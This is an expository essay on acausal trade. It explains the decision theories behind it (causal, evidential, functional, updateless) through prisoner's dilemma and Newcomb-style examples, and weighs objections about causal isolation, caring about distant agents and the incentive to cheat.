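# Objections to acausal trade and the replies to them

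## What acausal trade is and what the argument for it assumes

Acausal trade is cooperation between agents who have no causal contact with each other, in which each acts for the other's benefit because it expects the other to do the same. An agent here is anything that chooses between acts in order to get what it wants, such as a person, a civilisation or a computer program. Two such agents may be so far apart that no signal can ever pass between them. Each is then outside the other's light cone, the region of space and time with which an agent can exchange any influence. They cannot negotiate or sign an agreement, and neither will ever find out whether the other cooperated. Decision theorists and contributors to LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, have done most of the writing on the subject. Many people who meet the idea think it unreasonable, for quite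 different reasons.

Suppose that Ada and Ben each control a region of space, far beyond the other's reach, and that each cares about what happens in both regions. Ada can use her region selfishly, which is worth 10 to her and nothing to Ben. Or she can run it as a compromise between her wishes and his, which is worth 8 to her and 6 to him. Ben has the same two options with the roles reversed. Adding up what each gets from the two regions gives four possible outcomes:

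| | Ben compromises | Ben is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada compromises** | Ada 14, Ben 14 | Ada 8, Ben 16 |
| **Ada is selfish** | Ada 16, Ben 8 | Ada 10, Ben 10 |

When one agent compromises, it loses 2 and the other gains 6. This net gain is possible because the two want different things. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) describes such a case. One agent cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering is left. Another cares about art and interesting things, and lives where these abound but nobody has attended to the suffering. Each has nearly run out of useful things to do for its own cause, but could do a lot for the other's while giving up little.

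### The prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem

Whatever Ben does, Ada gets 2 more by being selfish: 16 rather than 14 if he compromises, and 10 rather than 8 if he does not. The same goes for Ben. But if both are selfish for this reason, each gets 10, when each would have got 14 if both had compromised. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and they call compromising "cooperating" and being selfish "defecting". *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Hofstadter 1983) recounts that Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood of the RAND Corporation discovered it in 1950 and that Albert Tucker named it. When the same players meet repeatedly, each can punish the other's defection in the next round, so cooperation has an ordinary explanation. Ada and Ben play a one-shot version, with no next round, and they cannot see each other.

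The other puzzle behind acausal trade is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A predictor with an excellent record sets two boxes before a player. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the player would take both. The predictor fills the boxes and leaves before the player chooses. Some people take only the opaque box, because players who do so usually get the million. Others take both, because the choice can no longer change what is in the opaque box, and taking both adds $1,000 either way.

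David Lewis argued in 1979 that the prisoner's dilemma is itself a Newcomb problem. If Ben thinks much as Ada does, his choice works like a prediction of hers, and her cooperating is like taking one box. *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas* (2022) uses Lewis's point to reconcile one-boxers and two-boxers by arguing that a player should take one box if the problem repeats indefinitely and both boxes if it occurs only once. This doesn't help the case for acausal trade, because Ada faces her problem only once. Anyone who wants her to compromise has to defend one-boxing in the case where the paper recommends taking both boxes.

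### Four decision theories

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. Ada can't affect Ben, so she treats his choice as settled but unknown and acts selfishly. In Newcomb's problem, she takes both boxes. Philosophers still dispute whether this is a defect of CDT or what a good theory should recommend.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act with the highest expected value, calculated using probabilities conditional on doing that act. Let *p* be the probability Ada gives to Ben's compromising if she compromises, and *q* the probability she gives to it if she is selfish. Compromise then has an expected value of 8 + 6*p* and selfishness 10 + 6*q*, so compromise is better when *p* − *q* is greater than one third. If Ben is an exact copy of Ada in an identical position, *p* is 1 and *q* is 0, so compromise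 is worth 14 and selfishness 10. If Ben is a stranger and her choice gives her no evidence about his, *p* equals *q*, and she is selfish, as she would be under CDT. Accepting EDT is therefore not enough to make someone an acausal trader, because the size of the gap between *p* and *q* has to be argued for separately.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT), under which an agent chooses the output of its decision procedure, taking into account every place where that procedure runs or is predicted. If Ben runs the same procedure as Ada, she is in effect choosing for both regions. FDT and EDT often lead to the same act. They seem to differ when an act is evidence of something bad but no copy or prediction of the agent is involved. Suppose a gene disposes people both to smoke and to fall ill, while smoking itself does no harm. Smoking is evidence of having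 the gene, so EDT seems to count against it. Under FDT the gene is irrelevant, because it neither runs nor predicts the smoker's reasoning. Defenders of EDT reply that the smoker's craving already reveals the gene, so the act adds no further evidence. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a journal referee's report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper that the referee later published, explains why FDT has struggled to win acceptance in academic philosophy and separately argues that it is wrong.

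Updateless decision theory (UDT) is closely related. A UDT agent chooses a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation it might meet, and ranks policies by how good they looked before it learnt which situation it was in. In the standard example, a trustworthy predictor tosses a coin. On tails, it asks the player for $100. On heads, it gives the player $10,000, but only if it predicts that the player would have paid on tails. Once the coin has landed tails, paying simply loses the player $100. But Oesterheld calculates that before the toss, a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950, so a follower of UDT pays. The example is relevant to trade because a partner who predicts Ada has to predict her policy, including what she would do in circumstances that may never arise for her.

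### From superrationality to acausal trade

The history of acausal trade usually starts with Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who wrote a column for *Scientific American*. In his June 1983 column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter 1985), he reported a game with twenty friends. Each friend was to send him one letter, C (cooperate) or D (defect), which would count as their move in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators would get $3 each, and two defectors would get $1 each. If a defector met a cooperator, the defector would get $5 and the cooperator nothing. Each friend would therefore collect $57 if everyone sent C, but only $19 if everyone sent D.

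Hofstadter thought that the right answer was C, and later arguments build on his reason. If reasoning alone settles the question, it settles it the same way for every good reasoner, just as schoolchildren in different places will all find that 507 divided by 13 is 39. Either all the players send C and get $57 each, or all of them send D and get $19 each, so each prefers that they all send C. Hofstadter denied that this involved any strange causation. A child who corrects her answer from 49 to 39 changes her belief about the answers in the other children's envelopes without changing the answers themselves. He called players superrational when each is rational, counts on the others to be rational, counts on them to do the same, and so on.

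Fourteen of Hofstadter's friends defected and six cooperated, which earned the defectors $43 each and the cooperators $15. Even the cooperators whose reasons he reports had not followed his argument. One of them, Charles Brenner, explained that he did not want to appear in an international journal as a defector. Hofstadter could reply that his friends had not thought hard enough, so the result does not refute him. It is still awkward for him, because his argument works only for a player who can count on the others to reason the same way. He had picked the players himself and knew them, yet he had expected a majority to cooperate.

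He was not quite the first to make the argument, and others soon extended it. Leslie (1991) imagined a double of himself in another half of the universe, who would throw a stone whenever he did. Leslie spoke of "quasi-causing" the double's act. No influence passes between the two, but someone who wants a bird killed there need only throw suitably here. Drescher (2006), in *Good and Real*, treated the prisoner's dilemma as arguably a form of Newcomb's problem and built an account of ethics on the connection. If defecting is right for one player, it is right for another in the same position, so a player has a self-interested reason to act the way she wants others to act, though she cannot cause them to. Drescher called the cooperation this account supports "subjunctive reciprocity", and LessWrong contributors know the account as "acausal subjunctive morality". He discussed it among people on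 Earth and never connected it to the many-worlds physics in the same book.

*Acausal trade* (Fox 2012), which Joshua Fox posted to the LessWrong wiki on 12 March 2012, dropped the requirement that the traders be alike. They need not be copies or have the same goals. Neither even has to know that the other exists, as long as each can assign some probability to there being an agent that would trade, and can weight its favours by that probability. Other editors have since revised the article, and it remains the usual introduction for newcomers. One reader, commenting on a 2020 repost titled *Gems from the wiki*, called it confusing, full of dubious assertions and wrong in various details, but conceded that it was well organised.

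Oesterheld (August 2017) applied Hofstadter's idea about similar agents to a new setting. He does not think that Hofstadter's conditions often hold between people on Earth, who are seldom alike enough and usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices provide. But the universe is probably vast, and if so, it probably contains many agents who reason about such problems roughly as we do, want different things, and will never meet us. He argued that each of them should give weight to the others' values, because doing so makes it more likely that the others do the same. He called this multiverse-wide superrationality. It is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), a name that already appears in the *Overview* (2017) of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which published his paper. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) recasts it as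 a bargaining problem between agents who are unsure of one another's values and circumstances.

### Reciprocity and correlation

Fox and Oesterheld describe different mechanisms, and several objections that are serious against one hardly touch the other.

In reciprocity, the mechanism Fox describes, Ada and Ben predict each other, and each helps only if it predicts help in return. They need not be alike, but each needs a good enough model of the other. LessWrong's *Acausal Trade* suggests that an agent could get one by knowing the other's source code, simulating the other, analysing its behaviour, or merely knowing that it is a powerful optimiser with a certain goal and working out what such an agent would do. These models deter defection, as contracts and reputation do in ordinary trade, because the partner of an agent who means to defect will, with some probability, have foreseen it and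 defected too. Mutual prediction is circular, however, because Ada must find out what Ben does in order to decide, and what Ben does depends on what she does. Some writers, including Critch in *Acausal normalcy* (2023), get round this by having the agents write proofs about each other instead of running simulations.

Oesterheld's mechanism relies on correlation, so Ada needs no detailed model of Ben. He only has to approach this kind of problem as she does, so that her choosing to compromise is evidence that he compromises too. "Correlation" here refers to Ada's probabilities and would not show up in data. Oesterheld notes that if two similar agents made the same decision every time, a record of their decisions would show no correlation, because neither agent ever varied.

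Reciprocity depends on knowledge of the partner, but that knowledge can destroy correlation, as Oesterheld shows with a story about a devious postal worker. A player in a game like Hofstadter's is about to post a card marked C when the postal worker, whose forecasts are nearly perfect, tells her that eighteen of her nineteen fellow players will defect. She can now learn almost nothing more about their choices from her own, so she no longer has a reason to cooperate, unless she had settled on a policy beforehand and keeps to it, as a follower of UDT would.

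The mechanisms also differ in whom they give an agent reason to help. A reciprocator helps those who would help her. Under correlation, Oesterheld explains in *Invitation to comment on a draft on multiverse-wide cooperation*, Ada may have reason to help an agent who can do nothing for her. Her helping is evidence that a third agent, in the same position relative to her as she is to the agent she helps, will be generous too. None of these agents has to check what the others do.

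Writers disagree about how deep the distinction between correlation and reciprocity goes. Oesterheld treats correlation as a special case of acausal trade in which the agents are similar enough that they don't need to model each other. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a set of answers to common objections, says that ECL is typically not acausal trade, because writers usually reserve that term for reciprocity. A reader replied there that the two may be much the same in practice. Suppose Ada knows that Ben resembles her except that she is weighing the correlation between them and he is not. That difference may break the correlation, so she has to ask whether it survives her own reasoning about it. She is then thinking about Ben's thinking about her, as a reciprocator does. The reply seems right about the reasoning, and it is a good reason to use "acausal trade" broadly, for both. The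 two still differ in practice because they face different objections. Doubt that distant minds resemble ours is an objection to relying on correlation, while doubt that anyone could predict a stranger in another galaxy is an objection to relying on reciprocity.

### The argument in six premises

Stated for Ada, the argument for acausal trade runs as follows.

1. (Partners) Beyond her reach there are agents, such as Ben, with whom a trade might be made.
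2. (Concern) What those agents do matters to her.
3. (Dependence) Their choice depends on hers in a way that should count in her decision.
4. (Knowledge) She can tell well enough what they want.
5. (Terms) She and they can settle terms without talking.
6. (Gain) Taking part brings her more than it costs, exploitation included.

So Ada should take part, which in the example means running her region as a compromise.

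The payoff table settles much of this by stipulating that Ben exists, that Ada cares about his region, that she knows what he would like done with hers, and that there is exactly one compromise to choose. That leaves Dependence as the premise to dispute, which is why so much of the literature focuses on it. Outside the table, the other premises also need defending, and doubt about one can make another harder to satisfy. If Ada gives Ben only a probability *r* of existing, she still gives up 2, but her expected return shrinks to 6 × *r* × (*p* − *q*). At even odds that Ben exists, the gap between *p* and *q* must exceed two thirds rather than one third. Stuart Armstrong's 2017 series *Acausal trade* starts from a model that includes this doubt, in which agents in separate rooms are unsure whether the other rooms are occupied. For simplicity, he assumes that the fair deal benefits each side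 equally, and so takes Terms for granted.

People raise three objections to dependence. The first, and usually the first to come up, is that Ada cannot affect Ben. People who press this on theoretical grounds may grant that the two choices are likely to match, and deny only that a match without causation is a reason to act. The second objection, aimed at reciprocity, is that Ada could cheat by letting Ben predict her help and then withholding it, so that his choice does not depend on what she finally does. The third, aimed at correlation, is that distant agents may not decide as we do. DiGiovanni (2025) sharpens this objection in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* by arguing that agents may be much more correlated with those who share their values, with whom they have nothing to trade, than with those who do not.

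Critics who say that nobody can know who is out there or what they want deny both Partners and Knowledge, and those who say that bargaining needs communication deny Terms. Three more objections concern Gain. The first is that a willingness to trade may invite extortion, in which another agent threatens to make things worse unless Ada complies. The second is that the calculation may be another Pascal's wager, in which a huge prize makes up for a tiny probability. The third is that the calculation may favour trade but still leave everyone with the same things to do as before.

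Concern is the premise that people attack least, although there is discussion on LessWrong of whether an agent can care about beings it will never meet and is not sure exist. The answer given there is that people already do. They care about suffering in countries they know nothing about, they wish that people long dead had suffered less, and they can be upset to hear that a distant artefact has been destroyed even when they have also heard that it never existed. These examples show that such concern is possible and even common, but not that anyone is obliged to have it. If Ada cared only about her own region, she would have nothing to gain from trading with Ben, so Oesterheld lists caring about the rest of the multiverse among the preconditions of his proposal.

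"Who's Afraid of Acausal Trades?", a LessWrong post of 26 March 2026 by the user edgecase64, lists objections gathered from conversations with three people and presents them only as anecdotal. They objected that there could be nothing outside our light cone to trade with, that we could never be certain enough to go ahead, that we would not want to deal with such beings anyway, that we do not control what they do, and that the idea sounds a lot like prayer. Each objection fits under one of the six premises. Nobody seems to have raised extortion or the difficulty of agreeing on terms, perhaps because these look like problems only to someone who already takes the idea half seriously. A commenter thought the list had missed the real problem, which is that a trader knows nothing in particular about the supposed partner and faces more possible partners than even a superintelligence could model.

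## The objection that nothing we do can affect isolated agents

Most people's first objection to acausal trade is that Ada cannot affect Ben, so nothing he does can give her a reason to compromise. Sidney Nagel, one of the friends who defected in Hofstadter's game, reasoned similarly and lost sleep over it. He wanted to cooperate but could not justify it because, as Oesterheld quotes him, "what I do isn't going to affect what anybody else does". Nagel could have broken the rules and telephoned the other players, whereas Ada has no way to reach Ben.

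### The dominance argument

Whatever Ben does, Ada gets 2 more by being selfish, so game theorists say that selfishness dominates compromise. If *b* is the probability that Ben compromises, and her act cannot change it, compromise is worth 8 + 6*b* to her and selfishness 10 + 6*b*, so selfishness is worth 2 more however likely Ben is to compromise.

Dominance reasoning sometimes fails. A student who reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, and that either way she will have had a nicer week if she does no work, forgets that working affects whether she passes. Everyone agrees that the reasoning is sound only when the cases are independent of the act, but they disagree about what kind of independence is needed. Causalists, who defend CDT, require only that the act have no influence on which case obtains. Evidentialists, who defend EDT, also require that it provide no evidence of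 which case obtains. Ben's choice is causally independent of Ada's, but if he thinks as she does, her choice is evidence of his. So the dominance argument will persuade only someone who already accepts the causalist's condition.

Causalists defend that condition by asking what a better-informed friend would advise. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow describes two boxes, Lefty and Righty, with identical contents. A predictor that the player knows is accurate put $100 in each box if it foresaw that she would take Lefty, and $10 in each if it foresaw that she would take Righty. An evidentialist would pay up to $90 to take Lefty instead of Righty. But a friend who could see into the boxes would find the same sum in both and think the payment a waste. Gallow argues that the player controls what she should believe about the money and mistakes this for control over the money. David Lewis called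 acting on such a mistake "managing the news".

Suppose Ada has a friend who knows what Ben will do. Whatever Ben does, the friend would want her to be selfish, and she can work this out without asking him. An evidentialist can reply that the friend's knowledge is the sort that destroys correlation, as the postal worker's forecast did, but that he hasn't shared it with Ada, and that agents who act on the advice they would have got tend to have partners who do the same. This reply is consistent, but it requires Ada to go against what she knows a well-meaning and better-informed friend would say, and many philosophers understandably won't accept that.

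### Playing against an exact copy

Critics of CDT usually begin with a case in which the two choices cannot differ. Suppose Ada and Ben are two runs of the same deterministic program, light years apart, with identical inputs, and each cares only about its own score. Neither can affect the other. But unless a machine breaks down, they will do the same thing, so one cannot get 16 while the other gets 8. Ada will get 14 if she compromises and 10 if she is selfish.

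Oesterheld uses a twenty-player variant of Hofstadter's game in which a player who sends C adds $2 to the winnings of each of the other nineteen, and one who sends D adds $5 to her own. Sending D dominates, and a lone defector would collect $43. But if the other nineteen are atom-for-atom copies of the player in identical surroundings, and decide deterministically, then either all twenty send C and get $38 each, or all twenty send D and get $5 each.

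People often respond that Ada could reason her way to compromise and then switch at the last moment. But her copy, Ben, would switch too, since he is the same program at the same step. If someone offered her a prize for acting differently from Ben, she could not win it by any method, however whimsical or elaborate, because he would use the same one.

Causalists can accept that the choices match and still say that Ada gives up 2 by compromising, because Ben was going to compromise anyway and she could have had 16 instead of 14. Evidentialists find this hard to make sense of, because for Ada to have been selfish, the program would have had to return a different answer, and then Ben would have been selfish as well. The causalist's arithmetic is also strange. If Ada starts out 99% sure that Ben will be selfish, CDT values compromise at 8.06, even though she knows she will get 14 if she compromises.

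Another objection is that Ada does not control Ben. Whoever ran the program twice is responsible for the match, and Ben controls Ada no more or less than she controls him. That seems right, but an evidentialist need not claim that Ada controls Ben, only that Ada should take into account what will be true if she compromises.

No partner beyond our light cone is likely to be an exact copy of us, so the argument also has to work for agents who are only similar. Oesterheld supposes that one player has forgotten a childhood memory, that another is better at basketball, and that one reads the instructions in Times New Roman and another in Arial. These differences shouldn't change how anyone reasons about the game, so the players' choices stay strongly correlated. How strong the correlation has to be depends on the payoffs. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* works through a prisoner's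 dilemma in which informing on the other player gains $1,000 and costs the other $1,000,000. Let *c* be the probability that the two players choose alike. Silence is then worth 1,000,000*c*, and informing is worth 1,000*c* + 1,001,000(1 − *c*), so silence is better once *c* is above 0.5005. In Ada's case compromise is worth 8 + 6*c* and selfishness 10 + 6(1 − *c*), so *c* has to be above two thirds. Someone who gives up CDT because of the copy case can still doubt that distant agents resemble us that closely.

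Rejecting CDT because of Ada's case is likely to have implications for everyday decisions too. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* argues for voting on the same grounds. One vote in a safe state almost certainly changes nothing, but a person's decision to vote is evidence that people like her vote too, and together they can decide an election. Oesterheld doubts that such reasoning often applies on Earth, noting that there are fewer agents here and that causal effects are likely to outweigh the correlations.

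### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Evidentialists also point out that one-boxers, who choose as evidentialists recommend, usually end up far richer than two-boxers in Newcomb's problem. Drescher suggested imagining that the player first practises with play money, as often as she likes. She finds the opaque box full whenever she takes it alone and empty whenever she takes both. It would be odd for her to expect a different result when she plays for real money.

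Lewis replied that the two-boxers never had a chance at the million. They faced an empty box and $1,000, and took all the money available. The one-boxers faced a full box and passed up an extra $1,000. On this view, the predictor is paying people to be irrational. Similarly, if a billionaire gave a fortune to everyone who believed that the moon was hollow, the believers would be richer than the rest of us but would still be wrong about the moon.

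This reply would be easier to accept if it also applied to the copy case, but in that case nobody hands out money for thinking a certain way.

The payoffs there depend only on what the two players do, and causalists do badly because each plays against another causalist. A causalist can still say she was unlucky in her partner, but this is an odd explanation because her partner reasons the same way she does.

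Following Yudkowsky, Oesterheld concludes that no experiment could decide between evidential and causal decision theory, because they disagree only about the results of acts that nobody performed. Suppose Ada compromises with her copy and gets 14. An evidentialist will say she would have got 10 by being selfish, and a causalist will say she would have got 16.

### Betting on the past

Arif Ahmed (2014), in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, offers a case with no predictor to blame. Bob has a slip of paper in his pocket with a proposition P on it. P states that the past was such as to cause the player to take Bet 2 now. She knows this, and must take one of two bets:

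| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Bet 1** | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| **Bet 2** | wins $1 | loses $10 |

A causalist reasons that she cannot influence the past, so she gives P the same probability *x* whichever bet she takes. Bet 1 is then worth 10*x* − (1 − *x*), or 11*x* − 1, and Bet 2 is worth *x* − 10(1 − *x*), or 11*x* − 10. Bet 1 is worth $9 more whatever *x* is. For an evidentialist, the probability of P depends on which bet she takes. Assuming that the past determines what she does, P is true if she takes Bet 2, which then wins $1, and false if she takes Bet 1, which then loses $1. So the evidentialist takes Bet 2. The causalist takes Bet 1 and loses $1, as she could have foreseen.

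The player cannot influence the past, just as Ada cannot influence Ben. If the player should still take Bet 2, then there is no general rule that agents should ignore connections between their choices and things they cannot affect.

Some defenders of CDT have tried to avoid this result. James Joyce has questioned whether the player faces a genuine decision, and Williamson and Sandgren have proposed amendments to the theory. Brian Hedden accepts Ahmed's verdict. He distinguishes what an act would cause from what would be true if one performed it, and argues that decisions should rest on the second. These responses need not help Ada, because even if the past would have been different had she acted differently, the difference might have nothing to do with Ben.

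Other causalists maintain their position. Gallow discusses a child with two presents under the tree, one for her and one for her sister. One contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. An oracle who can see the future tells her that the toy is in the present she will decorate with a sticker. On Gallow's account, the toy would be where Santa put it whichever present she decorated, so CDT gives her no reason to put the sticker on her own present rather than her sister's, even though doing so is tempting.

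### The sure loss

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) argue that a causalist will sometimes waste money. In their example, a seller predicts which of two boxes a buyer will take, if any, and puts $3 in each box she predicts he will not buy. She then offers him the boxes at $1 each, and he may buy one or neither. Her predictions are right three times out of four.

The seller cannot have predicted that the buyer would buy both boxes, so he must think that at least one of them has at least an even chance of containing $3. He values that box at $1.50 or more, which is above its $1 price, so a causalist buys it. But there is a three-in-four chance that the seller foresaw his choice and left that box empty. The box he buys contains 75 cents on average, so he loses an average of 25 cents.

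On Monday the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The causalist uses ordinary probabilities for his own future purchase, as he would for anyone else's. He expects to buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays the 20 cents. He has lost money for certain, when he could have lost nothing by refusing the offer on Monday and not buying a box on Tuesday.

A causalist can avoid a certain loss by choosing whole plans instead of single acts. Rothfus has developed a plan-based version of CDT, and others have defended "resolute" agents, who keep to a plan once they have adopted it. On Monday the boxes are already full or empty, so a causalist prefers the plan of refusing the seller's deal and then buying a box to the plan of paying. He keeps his 20 cents, but he still buys a box and still loses on average. If he could have settled on a plan before Sunday, when it might still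 have influenced the prediction, he would have planned to buy nothing.

None of these repairs gives Ada a reason to compromise. A plan can influence a seller who has not yet made her prediction, but Ada has never been able to influence Ben. So a causalist can answer the argument from sure loss and still deny Dependence.

### Cases against evidential decision theory

The best-known case on the other side is a gene that causes both smoking and cancer. As *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (Vassend, 2022) describes it, smokers are more likely than non-smokers to get cancer overall. But among people with the gene, smokers get cancer no more often than non-smokers, and the same is true among people without it. A naive evidentialist considers only the overall difference and gives up the pleasure of smoking for no benefit. A critic of acausal trade can accuse Ada of the same mistake. Perhaps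 something in their origins inclines both her and Ben to compromise, in which case her compromising is evidence of that shared inclination but doesn't cause it.

In 1982 Ellery Eells developed the usual defence, which is that the smoker's craving has already revealed the gene. Philosophers call the craving a "tickle" and the argument the tickle defence. Ahmed gives a similar example, in which someone wakes to find all his clocks broken and wonders whether to run to work. People who run to work are often late, but many of them run because they know they are late. He does not know the time, so running is no evidence that he is late.

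The tickle defence works only if the smoker notices what is influencing her. If the gene acted on her without her feeling anything, EDT might still count against smoking. The defence may also prove too much, because if Ada notices every inclination she shares with Ben, she may already know everything her choice could tell her about his. Eells defended taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so an evidentialist who wants to cooperate with a copy has to explain why that case is different. The most promising explanation is that Ada and her copy share the whole calculation, and she can't know how it comes out until she has finished it. If so, her choice is better evidence about partners who reason about the problem as she does than about those who merely have a similar temperament.

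Levinstein and Soares (2020) describe a case in which the tickle defence doesn't help. A reliable predictor finds out whether a house has termites, which would cost the owner $1,000,000. It sends him a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if exactly one of two things is true: he has termites, or he would pay on getting the letter. An owner who gets the letter and pays can infer that his house is sound, so an evidentialist pays. But owners who would pay have termites just as often as owners who wouldn't. Being willing to pay only changes whether an owner gets the letter when his house is sound or when it is infested.

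Ahmed has defended EDT even in this case. Followers of FDT and UDT do not pay, which is some reason to base acausal trade on those theories instead. But those theories also have a problem, because nobody has said precisely when two agents who are not exact copies count as running the same decision procedure, and Ada needs to know whether she and Ben do.

Vassend's own argument uses an example without predictors or genes. Someone with no technical skill has a computer that works well but occasionally freezes. She leaves it alone because she knows that doing so will not change the chance that it works, and that any tinkering will lower that chance. In EDT's terms, the first point would have to mean that the probability of the computer working if she leaves it alone equals the overall probability of it working. But the overall probability is an average over everything she might do. If tinkering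 lowers that average, the probability of the computer working if she leaves it alone must be above average, so the two things she knows cannot both be true in EDT's terms.

An evidentialist can answer that EDT still ranks the options correctly, since the computer is more likely to work if she leaves it alone than if she tinkers. Vassend mainly objects that EDT cannot represent her reasoning. If he is right, the theory has a serious fault, but we still don't know whether Ada should ignore her correlation with Ben.

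### How opinion divides

Vassend describes the debate between the two theories as a stalemate, and surveys of philosophers support this. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2009 PhilPapers survey, about 30% of professional philosophers favoured taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and about 20% favoured taking one. Oesterheld notes that specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favour taking both. In the latest survey, from 2020, roughly 39% favoured two boxes and 31% favoured one. The causal objection therefore has more support among philosophers than the reply to it, but not enough for anyone to be certain that it succeeds. Some philosophers argue that even a small credence in EDT is enough to act on when the stakes are high, which can be compared to Pascal's wager.

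Ordinary players do not follow the dominance argument. Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky (1992) ran prisoner's dilemmas in which 97% of players defected when told that the other had defected, 84% when told that the other had cooperated, and only 63% when told nothing. Someone who would defect whatever the other player did should also defect without knowing what the other did. The standard explanation is that the players were irrational. Oesterheld observes that evidential reasoning would also explain the pattern, since a player's own choice tells her most about the other's when she has no better information. He does not put much weight on this, and doubts that people have strong evidential intuitions in everyday life.

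### Cooperation that a causalist can accept

CDT does allow some cooperation between agents who can no longer affect each other. Oesterheld imagines a player who learns from a perfectly reliable being that it will copy her overnight and that she will play the donation game against the copies tomorrow. The being leaves her a book on using self-hypnosis to commit to any action. She will have no influence over the copies once they exist, but she can influence all of them today by changing herself before she is copied. So even a causalist who cares only about her own winnings should read the book. She could also make a single general commitment to act from now on in whatever way she would have wanted to commit to today.

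Such a commitment covers only copies and predictions made after it. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, there would still be many such copies, because the universe constantly splits into branches and each split produces near-copies of everyone in it. In an appendix to his paper, Oesterheld suggests that a causalist should therefore commit to cooperating with her later selves across the branches. Her commitment today would cause those selves to cooperate, even though they could not affect one another.

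This would be much more limited than the trade between Ada and Ben. It depends on an interpretation that between 10% and 50% of physicists accept, according to the tentative polls Oesterheld cites. It also gives a causalist no reason to cooperate with anyone whose history separated from hers before she made the commitment, which rules out Ben and every civilisation that arose independently of ours. Selves that have only just split want nearly the same things, so they would have little to trade until their values or circumstances diverged.

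A causalist may also cooperate if her partner predicts her by simulating her. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs a simulation so detailed that the player thinks she is equally likely to be the real player or the simulated one, and that she cares about the real player's winnings either way. Taking one box then has a half chance of causing the predictor to put in $1,000,000, while taking both has a half chance of gaining an extra $1,000. So she takes one box on purely causal grounds. Ada could reason the same way if Ben simulated her, provided that a simulated Ada would care how things went for the real one. This reasoning would not apply if Ben predicted her by some other means, or merely thought as she does.

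### Whether distant events matter

Some people who say that nothing outside our light cone matters are making a different objection, that what happens there is no concern of ours, whether or not our choices are evidence about it. This does not follow from our inability to affect such places, though the two claims are easy to confuse. People already care about strangers abroad and about the dead, so a mine collapse on another continent or a medieval famine can be bad news to someone who cannot help the victims.

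If distance in space is no reason to stop caring about the miners, and distance in time is no reason to stop caring about the famine's victims, a critic has to explain why being outside our light cone would be. She might point out that help could in principle reach the miners, but it can no longer reach the famine's victims, and we still care about them. She might instead say that the dead are part of our history, whereas the inhabitants of Ben's region have no connection with us. That difference is real, and she is free to care about it. But a famine in Ben's region is no less bad for the people in it, and most people who are troubled by famines are troubled by what the victims go through.

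Oesterheld infers that most people are altruistic to some extent but care more about what is near. He notes that most people in rich countries would rescue a child from a nearby pond but give fairly little to charity, and that they prefer local causes even when their money would do more good abroad. Suppose that Ada values events in Ben's region at only a fraction *w* of what the payoff table assumes. Ben's compromise is then worth 6*w* to her instead of 6, and she should compromise only if *w* × (*p* − *q*) is more than one third. If Ben is an exact copy, she can discount his region by nearly two thirds and still gain by compromising. With a weaker correlation, a smaller discount is enough to make the selfish choice better for her.

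If *w* is zero, no correlation is strong enough. A purely local Ada can accept EDT, agree that Ben will do whatever she does, and still be selfish. Oesterheld imagines the reverse case, a species called the Namuhs, who could live only under different laws of physics and who think a great deal about decision theory but care only about Namuhs. We can do nothing for them, so it doesn't matter to us that they reason as we do.

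Decision theory starts from what an agent wants, so it gives a purely local agent no reason to change her position. Oesterheld makes a similar point against Drescher's hope of deriving an "ought" from an "is", arguing that this kind of cooperation only serves values the agent already has. But fewer people may be purely local than would describe themselves that way. Oesterheld points out that people who refuse to kill or lie usually also want others to kill and lie less. Someone who would be sorry to learn that torture was common in a distant galaxy already cares about more than her own region.

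Even someone who cares only about herself may have something at stake if she is unsure whether she lives in a simulation. Paul Almond, whose work Oesterheld summarises, suggested that a civilisation might simulate others and treat their inhabitants kindly, because doing so would be evidence that other civilisations do the same and that it is living in a kind simulation. He also imagined a civilisation trying to obtain an afterlife this way. Its simulators would not be isolated from it, so this is not trade with someone like Ben. Oesterheld adds that the effect may be negligible. If any one civilisation could run far more simulations than there are unsimulated civilisations, most civilisations are simulated whatever any one of them decides.

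## The objection that each side would gain by cheating

Under reciprocity, Ben compromises only if he predicts that Ada will. Suppose he has predicted this and is running his region as a compromise. Ada could now be selfish and get 16 instead of 14. No court or loss of reputation deters her, because nobody she might trade with will ever find out. Ben can work this out as well as she can, so it is hard to see why he would have expected her to compromise.

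The standard reply is that if Ben is a good enough predictor, he also foresees Ada's last-minute change of mind, so he will have been selfish himself and cheating gets her 10. This is reasonable, but it assumes that Ben's prediction matches what Ada finally does, and not merely what she seemed likely to do.

### The apple and the charity

A LessWrong contributor defended acausal trade with a story about a student of history. She learns of a past civilisation that cared a great deal about having apples in particular places and would give to charity in return. She knows of nothing that destroyed it, so she thinks it probably has a descendant somewhere who would send $50 to a charity of her choice if she put an apple in the right spot. She will never hear whether the money arrived, but she decides it is a good bet and leaves the apple.

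A commenter replied that much of the story's appeal comes from assuming that the descendant will check the spot. If he does, the apple causes the donation, and the student only lacks confirmation that it was made. In the full acausal case, nobody checks. The descendant donates because he thinks that someone like the student probably exists and probably left an apple. But then the charity gets its $50 whether or not she leaves the apple, so she might as well eat it. The trade works only if what the descendant believes about her depends on what she does, even though nothing from her ever reaches him.

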